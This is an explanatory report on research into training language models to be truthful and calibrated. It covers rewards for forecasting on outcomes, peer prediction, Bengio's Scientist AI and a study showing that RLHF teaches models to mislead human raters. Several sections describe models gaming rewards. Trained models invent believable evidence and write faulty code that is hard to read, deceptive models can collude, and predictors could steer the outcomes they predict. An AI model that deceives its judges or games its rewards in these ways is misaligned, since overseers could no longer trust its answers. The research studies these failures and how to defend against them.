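The loophole exists because the model chooses which claim to make. In a forecasting exercise, the developers choose the question, so the model can't choose an obviously false claim, and a proper scoring rule is enough by itself. Developers rewarding the claims in a freely written essay would need to score them for usefulness as well as calibration.

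Damani and colleagues also tested their HotpotQA models on six other sets of questions. Training with the plain reward raised the average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with RLCR lowered it to 0.21, which is still large. The improvement came mostly from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its doubts. On HotpotQA itself, a model trained with the plain reward still had an error of 0.34 when it wrote out its doubts, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without doing so.

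### Turning old news into training questions

A sum has an answer key on the day someone writes it. *Future-as-Label* extends the method to events by treating the passage of time as the key. Turtel and colleagues built each training question in the following steps:

1. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and discarded any article without a clear publication time.
2. From the articles before the cutoff, an automated system wrote a yes-or-no question about something that would settle later.
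3. The predictor, a 32-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-32B, read only articles from before the cutoff and gave a probability.
4. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and decided whether the event had happened. The researchers dropped questions that it couldn't settle with high confidence.
5. The log score of the probability became the reward.

The resolver stayed fixed throughout. All the events happened after Qwen3-32B's original training data ended, so the model couldn't remember the results. The predictor reasoned through each question four times, ending each time with a probability. The training program compared each probability's score with the average of the four and did not separately score the quality of the reasoning.

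The researchers trained on 5,120 questions with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025, and tested on later ones. One test used 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website:

| Model on Metaculus questions | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | −0.721 |
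| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | −0.700 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | −0.683 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | −0.574 |

Taking the median of several forecasts barely helped, so the gain didn't come from averaging away random variation. Training also helped more than using a much larger model. But the untrained model was a poor forecaster. Answering 50% to every question would give a Brier score of 0.25, about as good as the untrained model's, and a log score of −0.693, which is better than the untrained model's. Some of the improvement may therefore have been easy to get.

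All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this method. They have released the trained model and the questions, so outsiders can check the result.

### What one event teaches

Suppose the model gives four forecasts for the same event, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. The log scores are −1.61, −0.69, −0.36 and −0.11, with an average of −0.69. The 0.9 forecast beats the average by the most, so the update increases its probability the most, whether or not the evidence justified 90%.

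The table below also shows what happens if the event doesn't occur. The last column assumes the evidence supports a probability of 70% and weights the two cases accordingly.

| Forecast | Lead over group average if it happens | Lead if it doesn't | Expected lead at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.92 | +0.88 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | +0.41 | +0.12 |
| 0.7 | +0.33 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | +0.59 | −1.20 | +0.05 |

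As in the earlier example, the honest forecast does best only on average, and here it doesn't come first in either outcome. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 90%. After one event, the overconfident forecaster is ahead 70% of the time. The chance that it is ahead falls to about 15% after ten independent events and about 4% after fifty.

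Smaller errors take much longer to show. The expected difference in log score between a forecast of 70% and one of 75% is only 0.0064 per event, while luck typically moves the difference by about 0.12 on a single event. The expected advantage reaches twice the typical effect of luck only after roughly 1,300 events. Questions about the same war or election each add less information, because their results tend to be correlated. Developers therefore need thousands of varied questions to teach fine distinctions between probabilities through outcome rewards.

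Comparing forecasts for the same event removes some of the noise, since an unpredictable event lowers all the scores in the group. But standard GRPO then divides each lead by the spread of the group's scores, and this can undo the work of the scoring rule. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, show that the division gives less weight to outcomes for which the scores are widely spread. In the example above, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.57 if the event happens and 0.77 if it doesn't. If the model gives the four forecasts equally often, and the group is large, training at that point pushes towards

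(0.7/0.57) ÷ (0.7/0.57 + 0.3/0.77) ≈ 0.76

instead of 0.70. When Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division, the division worsened both the Brier and the log scores and made forecasts too extreme. It had no significant effect on how often the model's favourite answer was right, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the damage. Turtel and Damani, each with colleagues, also leave this step out.

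### How the choice of scoring rule shapes the model

All proper scoring rules favour the same honest report, but they penalise errors differently. If an event happens after a model gave it a 1% chance instead of 10%, the Brier score worsens from 0.81 to 0.98 and the log score from −2.30 to −4.61. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether such differences affect what a model learns. Three of the five researchers again work for Lightning Rod Labs, and one of the other two is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on human forecasters.

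They trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions and tested them on 965 others. Each copy was trained with a different scoring rule, but all made eight forecasts per question and received the same number of updates. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score and two rules from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight on errors near 50%.

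| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | −0.559 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | −0.513 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | −0.519 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | −0.527 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | −0.522 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | −0.554 |

Every rule helped, though Beta(8,8) helped least and left calibration nearly as poor as before. The choice between the log and Brier rules made little difference to overall accuracy. The Brier-trained model had a slightly better Brier score in the main experiment, but when the researchers repeated both conditions three times, the log rule had the slightly better average, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The log rule still produced better calibration, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier rule.

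A statistical model then split each improvement into three sources. Bias means that forecasts are too high or too low on average, information means that they vary with things that predict the outcome, and noise means that they vary for no useful reason. As shares of the original model's estimated Brier score, the gains were:

| Rule | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
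| Brier | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

This contrast held across the repeated runs. Turtel and colleagues suggest that the log-trained model may suit someone who acts on individual forecasts and needs them to be consistent. A noisier but better-informed model may suit someone who can average several forecasts or wants to rank events by likelihood. They used one model and one set of settings, so other models might respond differently to the same rules.

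### Learning that most things don't happen

More than half of the estimated gain under both rules came from correcting bias. Only 27% of the training questions had the answer yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did. A model can earn a better score by learning that the events people ask about usually don't happen, without learning anything about particular events. *FutureWorld* gives the example of whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will be between 84 and 85°F. The answer is no on most days, so a low forecast will usually score well even if the model uses no information about the weather.

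The models in the scoring-rule study learned more than the base rate (how often events of some kind happen). On test questions where 28.5% of answers were yes, someone who always said 28.5% would get a Brier score of about 0.204, where lower is better. The best trained models reached 0.165, and they were also somewhat better than the original model at ranking likely events above unlikely ones.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, and compared it with the original on the same questions, with and without news articles as evidence. The questions often had several possible answers, so the Brier score added up the squared errors for every answer, and lower scores were better. The trained model was better by about 0.06 when both models read the same articles and by 0.035 when neither had any. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the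 articles. Without them, however, the trained model still forecast poorly. It scored 0.765, almost the same as the 0.771 from spreading the probability evenly across the answers.

Ye and colleagues addressed this by training the search for evidence as well as the final probability. Earlier methods usually gave the model a fixed set of articles. Under the new method, called AlphaBet, the model writes search queries, chooses articles to read and runs calculations before it forecasts, and training rewards all these steps together, based on the outcome. To test whether the model's searches had improved, the researchers gave the articles it found to other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both forecast slightly better with these articles than with those the original model had found, by 0.011 and 0.012. The trained model had become somewhat better at finding evidence, but more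 of its improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities.

### Few outcomes and long waits

An event gives one result, however long the model worked on its forecast. AlphaBet gets several scored forecasts from each result by asking about the same event on different dates. For an election in December, the model might make forecasts in September, October and November, using only the news available on each date. All three are scored once the result is known. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 forecasting tasks this way.

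On a set of 230 later events, the original model had a Brier score of 0.731. Training on one date per event reduced it to 0.668, and training on several dates reduced it to 0.626. The share of questions on which the model's top answer was right rose from 41.6% to 47.2% and then to 50.5%. Using several dates instead of one helped early forecasts most, lowering the score by 0.072 when the result was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 in the last three days. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because training rewarded each date separately and so didn't reward notes for improving later forecasts.

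Extra dates show the model how evidence develops, but there were still only 1,028 results, so extra dates reduce the effect of luck less than extra events would. If an unlikely candidate wins an election, the model learns the same misleading lesson from every forecast of that election.

Training on past events avoids the wait, but the events must have happened after the model's original training data ends, which limits the supply. The questions in *Future-as-Label* covered only seven months of forecast dates. If a newer model's training data includes last month's news, developers have almost no past events to use and must wait for new ones or continue to train older models.

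*FutureWorld* shortens the wait for outcomes by using questions that should settle the next day. At 20:00 each day, the system collects 500 of these questions, and the model must search the web at least once before forecasting. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the results, scores the stored forecasts with the Brier rule and updates the model. Three small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, were trained this way for eight days. Their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day in most subject areas. The trial was short, but it shows that delayed updates can work on live events and not only on replayed news.

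Even with a one-day limit, about 36% of the questions had no result that the system could retrieve on time. Some websites published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. The system discarded these questions, which wasted the work already done on them and meant the model learned only from events that finished on schedule and had prompt results. Waiting longer would recover some of the discarded questions, but the researchers leave this for future work.

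### Comparison with human forecasters

Outcome training has made these models better forecasters, but in the one direct comparison with people, the trained model still did worse. Ye and colleagues compared AlphaBet with the crowd's forecast for the same events. The original model's log score was 0.726 worse than the crowd's, and the trained model's was 0.399 worse. The original typically gave the actual outcome about half the probability that the crowd did, and the trained model gave it about two-thirds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no such training but was a stronger model to begin with, was 0.364 worse than the crowd when it used the same tools.

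A crowd is hard to beat because combining many forecasts cancels some of their individual errors, so the comparison doesn't show how AlphaBet would rank against a single skilled forecaster. The two studies by Turtel and colleagues don't show this either, because they compared models only with other models, even on questions from Metaculus. GLM-4.5-Air also dates from July 2025, and a stronger model might do much better after the same training.

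*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports that some systems that search for evidence have approached human accuracy on selected sets of questions. It warns that leaked articles or remembered answers can exaggerate a model's skill on past events. Live questions avoid this problem, but the models in *FutureWorld* could look up prediction-market odds while they searched, so their scores may partly reflect the bettors' judgement.

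## The case for training towards truth with neither reward

Rewarding a model when a judge believes its claims requires a judge the model can't fool, and rewarding it for how its claims turn out requires questions that somebody can settle. Some researchers want to avoid both requirements. Peer prediction scores a model's answer by how much it helps predict other models' answers. The Scientist AI, a design led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would be trained to explain a fixed body of evidence, with no reward for convincing people or for what happens after it answers.

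### Finding the better-informed answer

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The authors' slides introduce the method with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 and returns to its starting point. The correct answer is 4, although the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, because the trip around the large circle adds a turn. The puzzle appeared in 1982 in the SAT, an American university entrance test, and the person who set the question got the answer wrong. An outcome reward based on that answer key would have penalized the correct answer.

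Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that many others will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to expect anyone to say 4. An observer who can't do the geometry could therefore work out who is better informed by asking people to predict each other's answers.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, turns this into a payment rule for surveys. Respondents give their own answer and estimate how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted, and respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. If 30% of a group answers 4 but the group's average prediction was 15%, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. If the other 70% answer 3 and the average prediction was 85%, that answer scores −0.19, so the minority answer scores higher.

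Self-resolving prediction markets use a related idea for events that nobody can verify. Traders state probabilities one after another, and the market may close at random after any of them. It then scores most traders' forecasts against the last forecast, because the last trader has seen all the earlier ones and so should be the best informed.

Qiu and colleagues considered directly rewarding a model for predicting others accurately and for being hard to predict. This doesn't work well, because a model could exploit it by predicting honestly but answering the question at random. They therefore use a mechanism adapted from Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu, in which each model only answers the question and a separate model, the expert, makes the predictions.

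### The scoring formula

The expert estimates how likely model B is to give the answer it gave, first without seeing model A's answer and then after reading it. Model A's score is

ln P(B's answer | A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

This is the improvement in the expert's log score, with B's answer in place of the event. The full score sums these improvements over all the models being predicted and all the experts.

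Suppose that models answer the circle puzzle with 4 only 20% of the time. When one model privately concludes that the answer is 4, there is a 60% chance that another does too. When it concludes 3, the chance is 10%. The expert knows these figures. Model A has concluded 4 and can report this, say nothing useful, or falsely report 3:

| A's report | Expert's probability that B says 4 | A's score if B says 4 | A's score if B says 3 | A's expected score |
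|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | +1.10 | −0.69 | +0.38 |
| Nothing useful | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | −0.69 | +0.12 | −0.37 |

Honesty receives the highest reward even though most models answer 3, whereas a majority vote would have rewarded the lie. The expert doesn't need to decide which answer is correct, and impressing the expert doesn't increase A's reward unless it helps the expert predict B.

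The answers in the experiments were explanations of about 300 to 1,000 words, and the expert estimated the probability of the whole text. The score therefore depends more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

### What the theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues present a standard result that honesty is an equilibrium under this formula. If a model expects the others to answer honestly, it can't raise its expected score by lying. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The result assumes that all the models and experts share one prior, meaning they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. It also assumes that experts calculate probabilities correctly from that prior.

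Other equilibria may yield the same reward. If every model swapped "true" and "false" and the expert expected the swap, the answers would be just as useful for prediction. The formula alone doesn't make this less likely, but using an expert that already understands ordinary English does.

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. Models and experts may have different priors, provided these are drawn independently from the same population and don't differ too widely. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and experts. Suppose a question has four possible answers, one answer changes the probability of another by a factor of at most 1.65, and any two priors differ by at most the same factor. To guarantee with 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1, their formula requires about 720 models and 720 experts.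 Free text would require far more. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may work. The training experiment used only four models and one expert, so the case for that setup rests more on evidence than on the theorem.

### Tests on language models

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage. Their data covered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. Four copies of Llama answered the questions, one of them told to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, which is about sixty times smaller than Llama. The researchers used SmolLM's scores to make 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers and trained the damaged model to prefer the better ones. They used the correct answers only to measure the result.

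The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, and more than it did when a language model, even one with 7 billion parameters, judged the answers directly. However, three of the four copies that produced the answers were not told to deceive, so the experiment began with an honest majority.

In separate tests, Qiu and colleagues checked whether scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Language models used as judges did worse than random guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. They explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so its predictions depend heavily on the answer it has just read, improving a lot if the answer is honest and getting much worse if it is deceptive. They found a similar pattern with a model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

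The advantage disappeared with larger experts. The researchers also measured the correlation between each method's scores and the correctness of individual answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
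| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction tended to favour wrong answers with the largest expert. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no result are usually low, and that averages over whole subjects match accuracy better. They recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and using the best. That makes the method depend on answer keys again, and it assumes that an expert chosen on settled questions will also do well on unsettled ones.

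The results by subject make this assumption more doubtful. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction worked well in mathematics, but developers have less need for it there because mathematics already has plenty of answer keys.

### When models lie together

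The theorems cover the case where one model starts lying while the others stay honest, but not collusion, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is an open problem. Suppose three models all add the same invented detail to their answers. Each answer then helps the expert predict the other two, and all three may score well. Prediction markets face a similar danger when token holders vote on a result and earn money for agreeing with the majority.

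Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when they were in the minority, but better when they made up half the group or more. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The deceptive models were following instructions and weren't trained to coordinate, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would withstand models that had learned to collude for reward.

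A model may also have information that no other model has. If it can tell that this is so, it has no incentive to reveal the information, because that won't help anyone predict the others' answers. This is a serious limitation for developers who hope that advanced models will make discoveries. For both problems, Qiu and colleagues suggest using larger and more varied groups, possibly including people, to make collusion harder and to prevent any model from being sure that it alone has a piece of information. The slides describe these remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

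### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Peer prediction still rewards models for their answers, and models can raise that reward by working together. Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montréal, want to train a system so that it has nothing to gain from the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal case for such a system.

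Supporters of this approach worry that current training gives models goals that nobody chose. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. If developers then reward it for answers that people approve of, it has an incentive to influence those people. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares the alternative to the laws of physics. A good simulation of those laws would predict what happens next without favoring any outcome.

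### Marking facts and claims

The design starts by labelling every record in the training data. A record counts as a fact if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Other records become communication acts, which state only that a particular source said something, with details such as the date and place of publication. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy's false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, where the true statement is that Ptolemy wrote it. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a system trained on labelled data would learn more about the people making them without having to accept the claims.

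Training on these labels alone would produce only a good model of what people say. For the system to estimate what is true, its training must treat the truth of each claim as a possible explanation for why someone made it. Suppose a record shows that a company wrote "this drug works". One explanation is that the drug works, and another is that the company wants to sell it. The Predictor, the part of the system that assigns probabilities, must estimate the probability that the drug works, even if no record marks that as a fact. Users can then ask whether the drug works, instead of what someone would write about it.

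### Fitting the Bayesian posterior

Training aims to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after the evidence has updated an initial belief, the prior. For a claim X, Bayes' rule gives

P(X | evidence) = P(evidence | X) × P(X) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose the prior probability that the drug works is 50%. The company would advertise it as effective 95% of the time if it worked and 90% of the time if it didn't, so the advertisement raises the probability only to 51%. An independent laboratory would report success 80% of the time if the drug worked and 10% of the time if it didn't. Its report raises the probability to 89%, assuming the two sources err independently. The company's claim is weak evidence because the company would probably have made it even if the drug didn't work.

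The Predictor learns by reducing an objective, J, which is zero when its answers match the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. Because the posterior reflects the evidence rather than what eventually happens, it exists even for a claim that nobody will ever settle, as long as the claim is definitely true or false. The posterior also depends on the prior, and Bengio and colleagues propose a broad one that favours simpler causal explanations.

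Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, because it covers every statement expressible in words, mathematics or code. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that may help, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probabilities of these statements, and the system averages over several sets of statements. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it reports its estimate of the posterior without trying to influence anyone. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the evidence may be misleading or the approximation poor.

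### Consequence-invariant training

Training is consequence-invariant if no part of it rewards, penalizes or selects a Predictor because of what its answers would cause once people use them. This rules out rewarding a Predictor for pleasing users. It also rules out choosing between saved versions by how accurate their forecasts turn out to be after release, since that could favour a version that makes its own forecasts come true. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new training run, but may not use them to select the current Predictor.

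By this definition, some outcome rewards are more acceptable than others. *Future-as-Label* trains a model on events that finished before the model forecast them, so it creates no such loop. *FutureWorld* updates a model every day on the results of live forecasts, which could create a loop if people acted on the forecasts.

The Predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. A user could ask what would happen if the system announced a 30% chance of a bank failure. Training would reward the accuracy of the estimate, but not any effect the answer has on whether the bank fails. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating such hypothetical announcements is an open problem.

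The mathematical definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. Suppose a future coin toss is equally likely to land heads or tails. If developers swapped the labels "heads" and "tails" throughout the future, consequence-invariant training would run the same way with the labels swapped. A process that favoured Predictors because they led to heads would not meet this definition.

The protection is limited by the available symmetries. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that moves one step up or down at a time, with published predictions affecting the odds. A Predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. A Predictor's errors may also break the symmetry, even if its training doesn't, and much of the safety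 argument is about such errors.

### The safety argument

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with staying silent. If the estimated increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. A Predictor is dangerous if it would raise the risk of the harm above a chosen limit despite the guardrail.

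The argument assumes that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor checking the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm many healthy users, it might have to repeatedly approve dangerous replies to many people over a long period. The argument doesn't cover harm that a single honest mistake could cause.

It then assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with the same overall error, because most errors have nothing to do with the harm and few combinations of errors would support the same harmful plan. As an example, Bengio and colleagues take 100 critical replies to each of 100 users and suppose that 1% of Predictors would make any given dangerous error. If the errors were independent, the chance of a Predictor making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

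They stress that their theorem does not assume independence, and independence is doubtful here. One mistaken belief, such as thinking that a certain style of conversation is harmless, could produce thousands of errors at once. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, the chance of making all those errors would be 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The remaining premise about training is that it doesn't make dangerous Predictors much more common. Consequence-invariance supports this by removing any direct reward for causing harm, but training might still favour them by accident. The theorem combines these quantities:

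probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is short, so the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but say that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar levels of error, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. The system must also be safe when its answers match the posterior exactly. This requires a separate assumption, because many answers that each add a little risk could together cause serious harm.

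Even if every premise holds, the argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. People could still misuse an honest Predictor, or build an agent around it by asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

The proposal removes the judge from the reward but still needs someone to label the evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe what the labelling must achieve but don't give a complete method. Their examples show how hard it is to separate verified facts from things people say. They treat "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although people inferred it from measurements. In his talk, Bengio counts claims in scientific papers as things people say. Even a measurement usually reaches the data through an instrument or a report that could be wrong.

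A person or program therefore still makes judgements, but before training, so the Predictor can't earn a reward by persuading the labeller. Outsiders might try to persuade the labeller instead. When an audience member asked about people planting false data, Bengio said developers should reserve the factual label for data they know to be true and check where each record came from. Bengio and colleagues accept that this doesn't rule out attacks on the labelling process.

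Moral claims would enter the data as things people said. Bengio and colleagues take no position on whether such claims can be true, and they don't promise that the system would find moral truth if it exists. The method therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a question such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died.

### Whether "X is true" keeps its meaning

Most human writing would carry the communication label, and in subjects such as history, few statements would carry the factual one. A Predictor might then treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say X". Its answers would look sensible in most cases, but it would again be predicting human opinion.

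Bengio and colleagues argue that the real meaning of a claim explains the evidence more simply. If a drug works, that one fact helps to explain trial results, doctors' notes and news reports in several languages. A Predictor that gave the claim a different meaning would need extra assumptions to explain why these records fit together. The argument is weaker when the sources share a mistake. If almost everyone believes the same false claim and no measurement contradicts it, the simplest explanation for what they say may be that the claim is true.

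Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing answers to factual and communication versions of the same question or checking whether answers survive translation. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned that these meanings could drift. He has arguments against it but can't completely rule it out.

The system might also have information that it doesn't report. Getting a model to report such information is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Bengio claims only a partial solution. With enough data and computing power, people could trust the system's high-confidence answers that a statement is true or false, but it might still answer "unknown" about something it had worked out. For safety decisions, he would treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

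### From argument to working system

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests planned for each component. The safety paper that followed in July contains proofs and informal arguments but no results from a trained Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of that paper, calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the researchers propose experiments to test those assumptions.

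Building the system as described would be expensive because the Predictor has to start from random parameters. Starting from an existing language model could bring in the human drives that the design is meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues still suggest, as an early test, training an existing model further on labelled data with the new objective to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

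## How far a judge's belief drifts from the truth under training

Peer prediction and the Scientist AI don't use a judge because their designers expect training to teach a model to exploit one. Rising approval alone doesn't show exploitation, since better answers should also win more approval. Researchers therefore use questions with known answers, hide those answers from the judge, and compare the share of wrong answers it accepts (its false positive rate) before and after training.

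The drift depends heavily on who the judge is. Developers can give paid raters instructions, reading time and a bonus for being right. Users rate answers to their own questions, and may give a thumbs-up because an answer pleased them. A model judge doesn't get tired, but it usually stays the same throughout training, so a trick that works on it once will probably work again.

### Paid raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at looking right. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage from QuALITY, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs for exercises from the APPS collection. Each exercise had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if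 it passed all of them.

During training, the researchers used substitutes for human ratings. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, a pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its exercise. Strictly speaking, this is a weak outcome reward, but its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

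After training, 35 paid raters judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They judged both versions of the model on 250 questions per task.

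| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. The raters were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on reading-task answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

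Training made the models' mistakes harder to find. On the reading task, both the original and trained models invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's inventions more believable. The trained model also argued consistently for its answer, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's faulty programs had more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The original model's program for the same exercise passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to spot.

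Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the substitute rewards. On the reading task, raters often said they were unsure, because the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers. An outcome reward can therefore produce correct answers that people have no good reason to believe.

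### The missing passages

In 2026 three researchers disputed this study after inspecting its code and rerunning part of it. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the training program had cut each passage to about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), from an average of about 5,000. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the full and cut passages and found that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the cut text. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage.

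So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it. In the reviewers' runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could still raise its reward by writing arguments that sounded good.

According to the reviewers, the first author replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The reviewers answer that those judges had other information to help them check an argument, and that the paper never explains the choice. A table in the paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the answering model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Readers would therefore have learned little from the table.

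The reviewers then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2, which couldn't process the longest passages, with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had slipped from about 52% to about 50%.

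In a further run, the reviewers kept the newer model and the reasoning but left the passages out again. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, the level of guessing, so the passages clearly mattered a lot. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in the original setup. Contrary to the review's summary, the missing passages therefore can't be the whole cause of the original decline, and the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made a difference. Steady accuracy doesn't rule out harm, because a model that guesses can still learn to defend its guesses more convincingly. Only a new study with human raters could measure that.

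The reviewers didn't repeat the human study, test the task-specific reward model or rerun the whole programming experiment. Programs had to fit within 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. The reviewers also found that roughly a third of the programming problems had lost part of their text. This damage is much less severe than in the reading task, so the programming result, an 18-point rise in wrong answers accepted, is stronger than the reading result.

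The raters accepted more wrong answers after training, and the review does not contradict that. It does undermine the claim that an ordinary RLHF setup caused the increase, because developers would normally show a reward model the evidence it needs. The reading experiment is better evidence about a judge that cannot check a claim at all. Training with such a judge does not reward a model for being right. The rerun suggests that the result can be very different when the judge has the evidence and the model can find the answer.

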